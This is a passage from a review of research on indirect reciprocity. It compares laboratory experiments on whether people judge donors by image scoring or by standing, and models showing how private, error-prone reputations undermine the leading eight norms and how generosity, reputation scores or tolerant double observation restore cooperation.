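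The result also assumes that everyone judges by the same norm. It does not cover populations divided between, say, stern judges and image scorers, who would disagree about anyone who had just refused to help a defector. Glynatsi and colleagues also exclude cases where several deviant action rules are present at once.

Even with one shared norm, the result concerns whether cooperation lasts once it is common, not how it starts. ALLD is also stable under all eight assessment rules, because V is 0 when nobody discriminates. Under simple standing or stern judging with 2 per cent wrong labels, discriminators earn more than ALLD players only if they already make up about 21 per cent of the population.

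Finally, the leading eight require a lot of information. Somebody has to see each act and know the recipient's reputation. Under the six third-order norms, they must also know the donor's earlier reputation. *A tale of two defectors* adds that observers who judge by standing need to know the donor's intentions as well as her actions. Everyone then has to learn the verdict before the donor's next encounter. The models set the cost of observing and reporting, k, to zero, so no player can gain by leaving this work to others.

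## What information people use when they judge others

The leading eight norms all require observers to consider both an act and the reputation of the person it affected. Since about 2000, researchers have used laboratory donation games, usually with real money and anonymous players, to test whether people do this. They agree that people help those who have helped others, but disagree about whether people excuse someone for refusing to help a person with a bad reputation.

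### Do helpers receive more help?

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports an experiment with 79 Swiss students in eight groups. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes the design. The students played under pseudonyms, six times as donor and six times as recipient, and knew that direct reciprocity was impossible. A gift cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4. Before deciding whether to give, donors saw all of the recipient's earlier choices. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing.

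Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, repeated the experiment with 60 people in London. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 points above their group's average at the time, and those who got nothing had scores 0.46 points below it. In a second analysis, the effect was significant only when the researchers left out the 11 players who always or never gave. They also failed to reproduce a secondary finding, that people who seldom give are choosier about whom they help. But all nine earlier studies they found with a similar design had confirmed the main result.

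### Separating image scoring from standing

These results fit image scoring and standing equally well, because helpers usually look good under both rules. The rules differ in how they rate donors who refused to help a bad recipient, so experimenters compare how people treat these donors with how they treat donors who refused to help a good recipient. Image scorers would treat both groups the same. To test for stern judging, experimenters similarly compare how people treat donors who helped good recipients with how they treat donors who helped bad ones.

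In 2001, Milinski and three colleagues tested whether people judge others by image scoring or by standing. They formed 23 groups of six and added to each a seventh player whom they had secretly told to refuse every time. Image scorers and people who judge by standing would both refuse this player, but only image scorers would hold that refusal against the donor. Milinski's team reports that other players refused donors who had refused the seventh player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors seemed to expect this, since they compensated by refusing other people less often.

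In twelve groups, donors saw how their recipient had treated others and how those others had behaved. In the other eleven, they saw only how the recipient had treated others. The extra information made no obvious difference, but everyone had already watched all the earlier games. The comparison therefore shows only that a reminder didn't help, not how people use the information when they would otherwise lack it.

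Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, varied what donors knew about recipients. Depending on the condition, donors learned nothing, the recipient's last act, or both that act and the last act of the person it affected. The 192 participants played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Helping gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75.

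Second-order information increased giving at both costs, but apparently not because donors excused justified refusals. With first-order information only, donors helped 60 per cent of recipients who had last helped someone and 39 per cent of those who had refused. With second-order information, they helped 80 and 35 per cent. Almost all of the increase went to helpers. At the low cost, donors helped 75 per cent of people who had refused a refuser and 50 per cent of people who had refused a helper. At the high cost, they helped 32 and 29 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

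Bolton and colleagues nevertheless attribute the extra cooperation to being able to tell justified acts from unjustified ones. Milinski cites the same experiment as consistent with his own.

### What people choose to look up

Later experimenters let participants decide what to look at. Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, had 160 people play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also click on one of the three to see what the recipient had known when making it. This was free in six of those groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

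Donors asked for more information about a recipient's past acts in about a third of the decisions where they could. Refusals were the subject of 62.5 per cent of requests when asking was free and 87.5 per cent when it cost 5 points. Donors asked most often about recipients with a mixed record, whose past acts alone didn't settle whether to help them. They usually helped a recipient who turned out to have refused a defector, but helped much less if the recipient had refused a helper. Learning why a recipient had given help had a weaker effect.

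Individuals differed widely from these averages. Swakman and colleagues analysed each participant separately and found that the most common strategy used only first-order information. People who followed it helped 4 per cent of recipients who had refused three times and 81 per cent of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority reliably used second-order information, and all but one of them responded to the reasons for refusals. The standing norm describes their behaviour better than stern judging does. A few participants looked mainly at their own record and helped less often if they had recently helped twice.

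In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* (2018), Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues let 152 Japanese students see up to four of ten facts about a recipient, free of charge, before each decision on whether to help. Five of the facts were the recipient's latest acts. The other five showed how often the person affected by each act had helped in their own previous five decisions. Students most often chose two facts of each kind.

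Students who looked first at the recipient's acts and saw only refusals gave less help if the recipient had refused generous people. If they saw only help, it made no measurable difference who had received it. Students who looked first at the people the recipient had met and found that these were bad often went on to look up what the recipient had done, but what they found had no measurable effect on their decisions. Okada and colleagues call this selective inattention and compare it to staying, the norm labelled L7 among the leading eight, under which a donor's reputation doesn't change when she meets a bad recipient.

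This last result comes from only 254 decisions, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. In addition, the students' partners were computer programs, most of which responded only to how often a student had helped in her last five decisions, so students gained nothing by refusing to help defectors.

### How people rate a justified refusal

In a game, a donor's choice depends on her opinion of the recipient, but also on what she can afford and how she thinks others will judge her. To study opinions alone, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani asked people to rate someone described as having helped or refused to help (*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, 2020). They used three scenarios with 200 participants each. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker who asks is either always willing to cover for others or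 often takes time off for selfish reasons. The other scenarios involved a neighbour asking for advice and players in a donation game. Ratings ran from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the medians.

| Scenario | Helped a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person | Refused a good person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 13 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Personal advice | 13 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
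| Donation game | 11 | 11 | 9 | 8 |

The median rating for a justified refusal was exactly neutral in all three scenarios. The ratings formed a single cluster in the middle, whereas a mix of image scorers and people who judged by simple standing should have produced two clusters, one low and one high. Refusing a good person lowered ratings by three points more than refusing a bad one in the everyday stories, but by only one point more in the donation game, so studies that use laboratory games may underestimate how much people care about the reasons for a refusal.

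Whether neutral ratings are enough for stable cooperation depends on what raters mean by them. A neutral rating could mean leaving the donor's reputation unchanged, so that a good donor who refuses to help a defector stays good, as the leading eight norms require. It could also mean lowering her reputation from good to middling. Participants weren't told the donor's earlier reputation, so their ratings are consistent with both interpretations.

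Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors from 0 to 100. Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one, and donors who helped a good recipient about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one. Tateishi and Imada also divided participants into two groups by their taste in paintings. For donors who helped, the recipient's reputation changed ratings by about 6 points more when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other group. For donors who refused, group membership made no clear difference.

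When participants said whom they would help themselves, the result for refusals reversed. They were more willing to help someone who had refused a good recipient than someone who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada suggest that the good recipients, who had given five times out of five, may have seemed excessively generous, but they say they have no clear explanation. The choice was hypothetical and involved no money, so it is weaker evidence than the games. Still, people's ratings of others may not predict whom they will help.

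### Why people might ignore the reasons for a refusal

One explanation is that judging by standing takes more memory than image scoring. Suppose Ann refused Ben, who got his bad name by refusing someone else. An observer who judges Ann by standing has to know whether Ben's refusal was justified, which depends on the standing of the person he refused, and so on. Milinski points out that one gap in this history can leave the observer unable to decide, whereas someone with an image score of +15 will still have a high score if the observer missed a few of her acts. This could explain why Milinski's players, who had 16 rounds to keep track of, behaved like image scorers, while Swakman's participants, who had at most one explanation to read, often did not. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and Tateishi and Imada note that researchers have not yet tested the effect of memory load directly.

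People may also find that looking takes too much effort. When Swakman and colleagues charged 5 points for information, a fortieth of the cost of helping, participants requested less of it than when it was free. In *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers*, Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) also offered second-order information at a small price, in an experiment where donors could help, do nothing or pay to hurt the recipient. According to Tateishi and Imada, people who helped selectively were about twice as likely to rely on first-order information alone as to use both kinds. Models in which observation has a cost k start from this reluctance. Effort can't explain Okada's results, though, because those students looked at free information and then ignored some of it.

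A third possibility is that an observer learns little about a donor's motives when the donor refuses a bad person. Both a discriminator and an ALLD player would refuse Ben, so an observer who knows all about Ben still can't tell which of the two Ann is. Refusing a good person is much better evidence of selfishness, since a discriminator would do it only by mistake. It is therefore quite reasonable for someone who has seen a donor act only once to rate a justified refusal as neutral.

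### Paying to show that a refusal was justified

If observers can't tell why Ann refused to help, she could show them herself. Tanaka, Ohtsuki and Ohtsubo (2016), in *The price of being seen to be just*, studied a strategy in which a donor who refuses to help then throws away the money she saved. Observers regard her as good because she clearly didn't refuse in order to keep it. They need only first-order information, since they don't have to know anything about the recipient. The donor has to throw away as much as she would have spent on helping, or selfish players could keep some of the money and still be regarded as good.

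In their model, ALLD players receive help only until their first turn as donor. ALLC players do as well as signallers until an attempt to help fails by accident. After such a failure, a signaller pays c and keeps her good reputation, while an ALLC player has a bad reputation until she next has a chance to help. Signalling is stable against both strategies if the chance of another round is greater than 2c/(b + c), which is one third when b = 5 and c = 1. However, signalling is wasteful because nobody receives the money that signallers pay.

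Tanaka and colleagues ran two experiments with just over 100 Japanese students in each. Giving cost the donor 5 yen and provided the recipient with 10. Half of the students could throw away their 5 yen after refusing to give. The others had second-order information instead. All of them played against a computer program but believed they were playing with other people.

In the first experiment, 48 of the 52 students with the signalling option used it at least once. Students who refused mainly bad recipients used it 34 per cent of the time, while those who refused nearly everyone used it less than 1 per cent of the time. Donors gave more to refusers who had signalled than to those who had not, though they gave most to people who had helped. The students with second-order information did not distinguish between justified and unjustified refusals.

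Students couldn't see how other players had treated them in this experiment, but they could in the second, where most of the programmed players followed the strategy under study. Signalling increased, and students with second-order information now gave more to people who had refused a defector than to people who had refused a helper. People may learn to excuse justified refusals when they see others doing so, which could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Both experiments used programmed partners, so neither shows whether a group of real people would arrive at either norm on its own.

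### Evidence from outside the laboratory

People also contribute more when others can identify them. In an experiment Milinski describes, 20 groups of six played a game of contributing to a common fund, using one pseudonym for several rounds and another for several more. They contributed much more under the pseudonym they would also use in a donation game. *Helping in humans and other animals*, a review, points out that indirect reciprocity involves both this concern for reputation and voluntary help for people with good reputations. It argues that a prominent field study failed to show that people with good reputations receive such help.

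van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested that half on a website whose members do each other services for free. They created new profiles that differed only in their record of serving others, and sent requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to grant requests from profiles with a record of offering services. This shows that strangers reward helpers outside the laboratory, but since only the record of service varied, it can't separate image scoring from standing.

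The economic historian Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, which Bolton and colleagues cite, provides a historical case of justified defection. The Maghribi were eleventh-century merchants around the Mediterranean who employed agents overseas and wrote to each other about the agents' conduct. They agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If such an agent later traded on his own account, other agents could cheat him without being regarded as cheats. The Maghribi had an explicit rule and letters to consult, whereas most laboratory participants have to work out a norm for themselves.

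## How private and noisy opinions undermine cooperation

The leading eight norms sustain cooperation much less reliably when people judge separately, because a disagreement about one person can lead to disagreements about everyone who deals with that person.

### How one mistake spreads

Models of private assessment record opinions in an image matrix, with a row for each observer and a column for each person observed. Each cell shows whether that observer regards that person as good or bad. A group of 50 people needs 2,500 cells. Under public assessment, all the cells in a column are the same, so a single row describes the whole group.

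Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, trace a mistake through a group of three, here called Ann, Ben and Carl, who all regard each other as good. Ben helps Ann, but Carl mistakenly records Ben as bad. When Carl later has the chance to help Ben, he refuses, which is justified defection given what he believes. But Ann and Ben both regard Ben as good, so they see Carl refuse a good person and record him as bad.

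Now suppose Ann meets Carl as a recipient. Under simple standing or stern judging she refuses, and Ben agrees that she was right. Carl regards himself as good, so to him her refusal looks unjustified, and he records Ann as bad. The image matrix then looks like this:

| Observer | Opinion of Ann | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | good | good | bad |
| Ben | good | good | bad |
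| Carl | bad | bad | good |

Everyone has followed the norm and Carl has made the only mistake, yet four of the six opinions they hold of each other are now bad. A public mistake, shared by all three, would have done less damage because they would all have regarded Ben as bad, accepted Carl's refusal, and forgiven Ben the next time he helped someone good.

Whether the group recovers depends on how observers judge help for a bad recipient. Suppose Ben next helps Ann. Under simple standing, Carl approves of anything a donor does to a bad recipient, so he forgives Ben. Under stern judging, Carl disapproves of helping a bad person, so he still regards Ben as bad. If Ben instead refuses to help Carl, Carl disapproves of that too. As long as everyone follows stern judging, neither side does anything the other approves of, and the split lasts until someone makes another mistake.

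Hilbe and colleagues calculated how larger groups recover from a single disagreement if everyone sees every act and nobody makes another mistake. Groups always recover under L1, L2, L3 and L5, and almost always under L4 and L7. Under L6 (stern judging) and L8, a group of 50 has a 2 per cent chance of splitting permanently. When it recovers, it takes about 175 rounds on average, with one act per round, compared with 49 to 57 rounds under L1 and L3.

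The calculation behind the 2 per cent risk leaves out further mistakes. If each of 50 people sees an act with probability 0.9 and misperceives it with probability 0.05, more than two people on average misperceive each act. Even under L1 and L3, more than 100 new misperceptions would occur before the group recovered from one.

### The leading eight under private assessment

Hilbe and colleagues ran their main simulations with 50 players, q = 0.9 for bystanders, μ = 0.05, b = 5 and c = 1. Players could choose between ALLC, ALLD and one of the leading eight norms. New strategies appeared so rarely that each one had either taken over or died out before the next arrived. The model was run separately for each norm, and the table gives the percentage of time the population spent with each strategy.

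| Norm | Time with the norm | Time with ALLC | Time with ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | 30.0 | 4.3 | 65.8 |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 89.1 | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| L3 (simple standing) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 99.4 |
| L4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| L5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| L6 (stern judging) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| L7 (staying) | 24.4 | 5.5 | 70.1 |
| L8 (judging) | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Only L1, L2 and L7 supported any cooperation. Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, a bad donor becomes good by refusing to help a bad recipient, so defectors can earn good reputations by meeting other defectors, and this becomes easier as defectors become more common. In a mixed population with equal numbers of ALLC players, ALLD players and followers of the norm, the followers regarded 31 per cent of ALLD players as good under L3 and L4, 42 per cent under L5 and 50 per cent under L6. In a population of defectors, a single follower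 of any of these four norms had less than a one in a thousand chance of taking over, compared with one in 50 for a strategy with no advantage or disadvantage.

L8 does not reward defectors in this way, but its followers come to see everyone as bad, so they never help anyone. They therefore earn the same as ALLD players, and each strategy prevails half the time.

Under L1 and L7, the population cycled between strategies. A lone ALLC player had a 0.097 probability of taking over an L1 population, almost five times that of a strategy with no advantage. ALLD players then easily displaced ALLC players. A lone L1 player had only a 0.043 probability of displacing ALLD, so the population spent about two thirds of its time defecting. L7 also can't get started if everyone begins with a bad reputation, because a bad donor can become good only by helping a good recipient.

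Consistent standing (L2) did best because it kept out players who always cooperate (ALLC). A lone ALLC player took over an L2 population with a probability of 0.002. L2 displaced defectors with a probability of 0.017, which was lower than L1's. Under L2, unlike L1, a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Stern judging also makes such a donor bad, but it requires two bad players to refuse each other, whereas L2 requires them to help.

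Even with L2 available, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of observation. L2 keeps ALLC players out by disapproving of good players who help bad ones, but this judgment also spreads disagreement. If Ann is good and helps Ben, observers who think Ben is good approve of her, and those who think he is bad disapprove. As a result, L2 players often refuse to help each other. When everyone followed L2 and saw every act, players helped less than 70 per cent of the time once the error rate passed 5 per cent.

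L2's 89 per cent share also depends on which strategies it competes with. Hilbe and colleagues found that some strategies that differ from L2 in a single judgment or action can displace it, even where ALLC and ALLD players cannot.

The simulations also showed, surprisingly, that cooperation was highest when the benefit of help, b, was intermediate relative to its cost. Defectors took over when b was small, as one would expect, but ALLC players took over when it was large.

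### Why independent opinions make discriminating pointless

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) explain many of these results by how closely people's opinions agree. They begin with the extreme case where only one randomly chosen person observes each act. Ann and Carl then base their opinions of Ben on different acts, so their opinions are statistically independent.

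Suppose everyone follows the same second-order norm except for one deviant. She helps others with probability x, and they help her with probability y. Murase and Hilbe prove that

y = P_b x + P_0.

P_0 is the help she would receive if she never helped anyone. The slope P_b measures how much more help she receives by giving more, and can be read as a measure of assortment. If the others are discriminators,

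P_b = h r_G + (1 − h) r_B.

Here, helping instead of refusing raises her chance of a good label from an observer by r_G if the observer regards the recipient as good, and by r_B if the observer regards the recipient as bad.

The relationship is a straight line because the deviant can't tell which recipients the observer likes. The observer regards a share h of those she helps as good, and the same share of those she refuses, however she chooses whom to help, so her reputation depends only on the total amount of help she gives.

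Over one turn in each role, her payoff is

by − cx = (bP_b − c)x + bP_0.

If bP_b is greater than c, every additional act of help raises her payoff, so her best reply is to always help (ALLC). If bP_b is less than c, her best reply is to never help (ALLD). Helping some recipients and refusing others never gives her a higher payoff than the better of these two strategies.

The remaining possibility is that bP_b equals c. Every strategy then earns the same, so discriminators are at most neutrally stable, which means that rivals have no advantage but can still spread by chance. This happens under generous scoring, a version of image scoring in which observers forgive the share of refusals that makes bP_b equal c.

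The table applies the formula to the four common assessment rules, assuming that observers assign the wrong label 2 per cent of the time (μ = 0.02). This gives r_G = 1 − 2μ = 0.96 under every rule.

| Assessment rule | r_B | Share of good opinions, h | Slope, P_b | Best reply if b = 5 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.96 | ALLC |
| Simple standing | 0 | 0.875 | 0.84 | ALLC |
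| Stern judging | −0.96 | 0.5 | 0 | ALLD |
| Shunning | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | ALLD |

Under simple standing, a donor deserves a bad label only if she refuses someone the observer regards as good. This happens when she regards the recipient as bad, with probability 1 − h, and the observer regards the same recipient as good, with probability h. The share of good opinions therefore satisfies

h = 0.98 − 0.96h(1 − h),

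which gives h = 0.875. One opinion in eight is bad, compared with one in 50 under public assessment with the same error rate. Discriminators help 87.5 per cent of the time and earn 4 × 0.875 = 3.5. A rare ALLC player has a good label 98 per cent of the time and earns 5 × 0.98 − 1 = 3.9, so ALLC spreads.

Stern judging fails completely, because no benefit, however large, makes helping worthwhile. An observer labels a donor good if the two agree about the recipient. If opinions are independent and half of them are good, the two agree only half the time, so half of the new labels are good as well. A good label then carries no information, and helping earns one no more often than refusing.

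Murase and Hilbe consider a player who helps 87.5 per cent of recipients, chosen at random, in a population that follows simple standing. To any observer, she looks just like a discriminator. She therefore earns the same as everyone else, and her strategy can spread by chance, however common it already is. More detailed reputations and more complicated norms don't help, because a donor still doesn't know what the observer thinks of the recipient.

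The proof covers populations with at most two strategies, so a mixture of several might still sustain cooperation. In earlier models with independent opinions, simple standing and ALLC players settled into a mixture that kept defectors out. Murase and Hilbe say it is not known whether such a mixture would resist a wider range of strategies.

### How agreement restores stability

If opinions partly agree, Ann's opinion of Ben helps her predict how others will judge what she does to him. Let h_G be the chance that an observer regards Ben as good if Ann does, and h_B the chance if Ann regards him as bad. When opinions are independent, both equal h. Under public assessment, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0. Murase and Hilbe measure opinion synchronization by h_G.

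Ann should help people she regards as good if

b[h_G r_G + (1 − h_G) r_B] > c,

and refuse people she regards as bad if

b[h_B r_G + (1 − h_B) r_B] < c.

Discriminating is her best reply if both conditions hold. When opinions are independent, both brackets equal P_b, so the conditions contradict each other. Under image scoring, r_G and r_B are the same, so the brackets are equal and the conditions contradict each other however closely people agree.

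It can make simple standing work, but only for some values of the benefit b and cost c of helping. Suppose that everyone watches every act and judges it separately, with a small probability μ of making a mistake. Ann then regards about 2μ of the population as bad. She has misjudged half of these people, and nearly everyone else regards them as good. The other half have bad reputations with nearly everyone, usually because they refused to help someone they had misjudged.

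So when Ann refuses someone she regards as bad, most observers disapprove about half the time. She saves c but has about an even chance of losing b later, so refusing is worth it only if b is less than about 2c. With b = 5 and c = 1, she would save 1 and lose about 2.5 on average, so she does better to help everyone. A larger benefit can therefore undermine cooperation, because Ann loses more when observers disapprove of her refusal.

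In Murase and Hilbe's simulations of this case, with 100 players and μ = 0.02, h_G was about 0.98. According to their formulas, simple standing is then stable if b is between about 1.06 and 2.1 times c. For it to be stable at b = 5c, h_G would have to be about 0.995.

Stern judging needs much less agreement. Discriminators can then resist ALLC players at any benefit, and they resist defectors if

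(2h_G − 1)(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, h_G only has to exceed about 0.60. Stern judging doesn't produce this much agreement by itself. Even when everyone watches the same acts, h_G is 0.5, as if opinions were independent, so the agreement has to come from another source, such as gossip. A stable population also may not be very cooperative. When h_G is just above the minimum, only about 56 per cent of opinions are good, and discriminators help only about 56 per cent of the time.

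Murase and Hilbe suggest that people agree more easily in small groups, and that this may limit how large a cooperative group can become. This is plausible, but they assume a large population in their analysis and don't test the idea.

### Which norms survive when many people watch

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also study populations in which everyone watches each act and then judges it separately. In the paper with the three-person example, they tested each of the 16 second-order assessment rules against the other 15, with all players acting as discriminators. Simple standing was evolutionarily stable for a range of benefits, and shunning for a much narrower range. The only other stable rule was to regard everyone as bad, which produces no cooperation.

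Stern judging was never stable, because half the population regarded any given person as good, whatever that person did. Murase and Hilbe cite a 2013 study by Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki as also finding that stern judging is unstable when people judge privately. Uchida had earlier studied how private information affects indirect reciprocity, in 2010.

A companion paper, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, covers all eight norms but only two rival strategies, always cooperating (ALLC) and always defecting (ALLD). The norms fall into three groups according to how observers judge donors who help a bad recipient.

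Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good, so observers who disagree about the recipient still agree that the donor is good. As errors in assigning reputations become rare, nearly all intended help goes ahead. But ALLC players also keep their good reputations, so these norms are stable only if b is between c and 2c.

Under L2 and L5, a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Disagreements spread until a donor whom observers regard as bad helps somebody. Everyone approves of this help, whatever they think of the recipient. Players help about 80 per cent of the time when errors in assigning reputations are rare. These norms are stable over a wider range of benefits than the first four because players who always cooperate (ALLC) lose their good reputations.

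Under L6 and L8, observers disapprove of anyone who helps a bad recipient, whatever the donor's previous reputation. Nothing stops disagreements from spreading, and cooperation collapses. Observers consider others good about half the time under L6, and less often under L8.

The two papers seem to disagree about simple standing. In the first, it resisted every other assessment rule at b = 3c with an error rate of 10 per cent, and its stable range widened as errors became rarer. In the second, the upper limit of that range approaches 2c as errors become rare. The likely reason is that the papers differ in the most generous rival that simple standing faces. In the second paper, this rival is an ALLC player, who helps everyone. In the first, it is a player who tries to regard everyone as good but mistakenly judges some people bad and refuses to help them.

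When mistakes are rare, a discriminator refuses to help a fraction of about 2μ of recipients, and most observers disapprove of half of these refusals. An ALLC player helps these recipients too, at an extra cost of 2μc, but avoids the disapproval and so gains about μb. She does better than the discriminator if b is greater than 2c. The player who tries to regard everyone as good misjudges as many people as anyone else, so she loses as much through refusals that observers disapprove of. She also bears the cost of helping people with bad reputations and gets nothing in return.

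Hilbe and colleagues' results fit the companion paper better than their table suggests. They set b to 5c, above the upper limit for L1, L3, L4 and L7, and in their simulations ALLC players readily displaced all four norms but seldom displaced L2 or L5. Yet L2 prevailed 89 per cent of the time and L5 almost never. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki ask only whether a norm can resist rivals once everyone follows it, which L5 can do. Hilbe and colleagues also let the population fall into defection and measured how long it stayed there. L5 almost never displaced ALLD because it lets defectors earn good reputations from each other.

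The number of observers explains why Murase and Hilbe find no stable cooperation in their extreme case while Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find some. Under simple standing, seeing the same act brings people's opinions into agreement, and this agreement disappears if only one person sees each act. Murase and Hilbe simulated the cases in between, using a norm halfway between simple standing and stern judging. As q fell and fewer people saw each act, the range of benefits at which discriminators were stable narrowed, and it vanished as q approached zero.

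When opinions partly agree, Murase and Hilbe, like Glynatsi and colleagues, test stability only against players with other action rules, not against players who judge people differently. Such a rival might succeed if this way of judging brought the rival's opinions closer to those of others, since Ann earns more when she can predict how others will judge her.

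## Ways of judging that keep private opinions aligned

A central record or gossip can align people's opinions, but both require somebody to pass information on. Modellers have also looked for changes to the norms that would let people judge separately and still mostly agree.

### Occasional generosity

Generosity works well in direct reciprocity. When a mistake sets off alternating refusals between Tit For Tat players, occasionally helping after a refusal ends them. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests two versions of this idea on the leading eight. With assessment generosity, observers occasionally regard a donor as good when they would normally regard her as bad, and with action generosity, donors occasionally help when they would normally refuse.

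Assessment generosity made L1 players misjudge each other and defectors more often. In a group of 90 with equal numbers of L1, ALLC and ALLD players, where observers misperceived 5 per cent of acts, L1 players regarded each other as bad 11.6 per cent of the time and defectors as good 7.5 per cent of the time. When they were generous, forgiving 5 per cent of the donors they would have judged bad, these figures rose to 12.5 and 13.9 per cent. Even without misperceptions, this much generosity led L1 players to regard each other as bad 4.1 per cent of the time.

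Forgiveness causes disagreement because nobody else knows about it. If Ann privately forgives Ben and Carl doesn't, their disagreement spreads just as it would after a mistake.

Action generosity avoids this problem because observers can see the help. It slightly improved L1 players' opinions of each other, but they also lost payoff by helping defectors. When strategies could spread, with the same benefit, cost and error rate as in Hilbe's simulations, a moderate amount of action generosity raised the share of time the population spent with ALLD from 65.8 to 67.0 per cent. Assessment generosity raised it to 78.6 per cent. Only L7 gained from action generosity, with its share of the time rising from 24.3 to 27.4 per cent. L2, the most successful of the eight, did best with no generosity.

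Generous scoring, the forgiving version of image scoring, shows that forgiveness itself isn't the problem. When opinions are public and errors are rare, observers using this rule forgive a share 1 − c/b of refusals, or four in five when b = 5 and c = 1. They always judge a donor who helps as good, whereas under four of the leading eight norms a good donor can lose her reputation by helping.

### Scores instead of labels

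*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two labels with scores from −5 to +5. Each observer keeps her own scores, adding a point when the norm approves of an act and subtracting one when it doesn't. She treats anyone with a score of 0 or more as good, both when judging others' acts and when deciding whom to help. If Ann gives Ben a score of 4 and misreads one of his acts, he drops to 3 but still counts as good, so she still helps him.

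The change made four of the leading eight much more successful. Each strategy competed with ALLC and ALLD in a population of 50 players (q = 0.9, μ = 0.05, b = 5, c = 1). The population spent more than 80 per cent of its time with L1, L2 or L7 when that strategy was available, and almost 70 per cent with L8. With two labels, only L2 had exceeded 50 per cent. Cooperation under L1, L2 and L7 reached almost 90 per cent, and it stayed above 80 per cent when the error rate doubled.

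L3, L4, L5 and L6 still failed, because defectors gain points by refusing to help each other. Scores protect people from occasional misjudgments, but defectors gain these points when observers apply the norm correctly. Schmid and colleagues therefore add to Ohtsuki and Iwasa's requirements that observers must not approve when one bad person refuses to help another.

ALLC players earn about the same as followers of the four successful norms, so they can still spread by chance and allow defectors to invade. Cooperation is still frequent because followers of these norms replace defectors fairly easily. A larger benefit from being helped also increases cooperation in this model, whereas with two labels it eventually favoured ALLC players. This is probably because followers of the norm now seldom refuse to help each other by mistake, so ALLC players gain little by helping everyone.

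Scores also speed up recovery from a single disagreement. With a scale from −3 to +3 and no further errors, a group recovers in about as many rounds as it has members under L1, L3, L4 and L7, and in about 1.3 times as many under the other norms. A group of 50 using stern judging needs about 65 rounds with scores, compared with 175 with labels.

The drawback is that observers take longer to recognise a defector. Someone with a score of +5 can refuse five good recipients before a sixth refusal makes him bad. A scale with fewer than eleven levels produced more cooperation for this reason, although three levels were too few for L2, whose share of the time fell from 89 to 46 per cent. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) found a similar drawback with continuous reputations in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*. If opinions respond only weakly to what people do,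 cooperation needs a larger benefit relative to its cost to be stable.

### Look twice, forgive once

Two observations may be enough to keep private opinions aligned if observers are tolerant. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, studied observers who each look at two of a person's acts and regard her as good if they approve of at least one. Different observers may look at different acts.

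Image scoring gives the simplest illustration. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, 2 per cent of intended help fails and observers misjudge 2 per cent of acts. If a share h of opinions are good, an act looks good with probability

p = 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.98h.

If observers look once, h = p, and 34 per cent of opinions are good. If they look twice and forgive one refusal, h = 1 − (1 − p)², and 99.8 per cent are good. If they look twice and require both acts to be good, h = p², and almost nobody has a good reputation. Looking twice without forgiving is therefore worse than looking once, because observers have two chances to see something bad.

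Tolerance also makes refusing bad recipients worthwhile. With tolerance, a refusal damages a donor's reputation only with observers who disapprove of the other act they see, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. With b = 5 and c = 1, refusing saves her 1 and loses her about 0.4 in later help.

Under stern judging, agreement builds up if observers look at two of a donor's acts and think well of the donor when they approve of at least one. If opinions are independent and half of them are good, an observer approves of half of a donor's acts, but she approves of at least one out of two 75 per cent of the time. As the share of good opinions rises, donors and observers agree about recipients more often. Repeating the calculation raises that share to 85 per cent, then 92 per cent, and eventually about 99.8 per cent.

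Michel-Mata and colleagues found that these tolerant discriminators could resist both ALLC and ALLD under all four common assessment rules. At b = 5 and c = 1, players under image scoring and stern judging tried to help in more than 99.8 per cent of encounters. But a few tolerant discriminators can't displace defectors under stern judging. In a population of defectors, an observer who looks twice considers about 62 per cent of them good, because she approves when they refuse to help people she considers bad. She then helps those she considers good and gets little in return.

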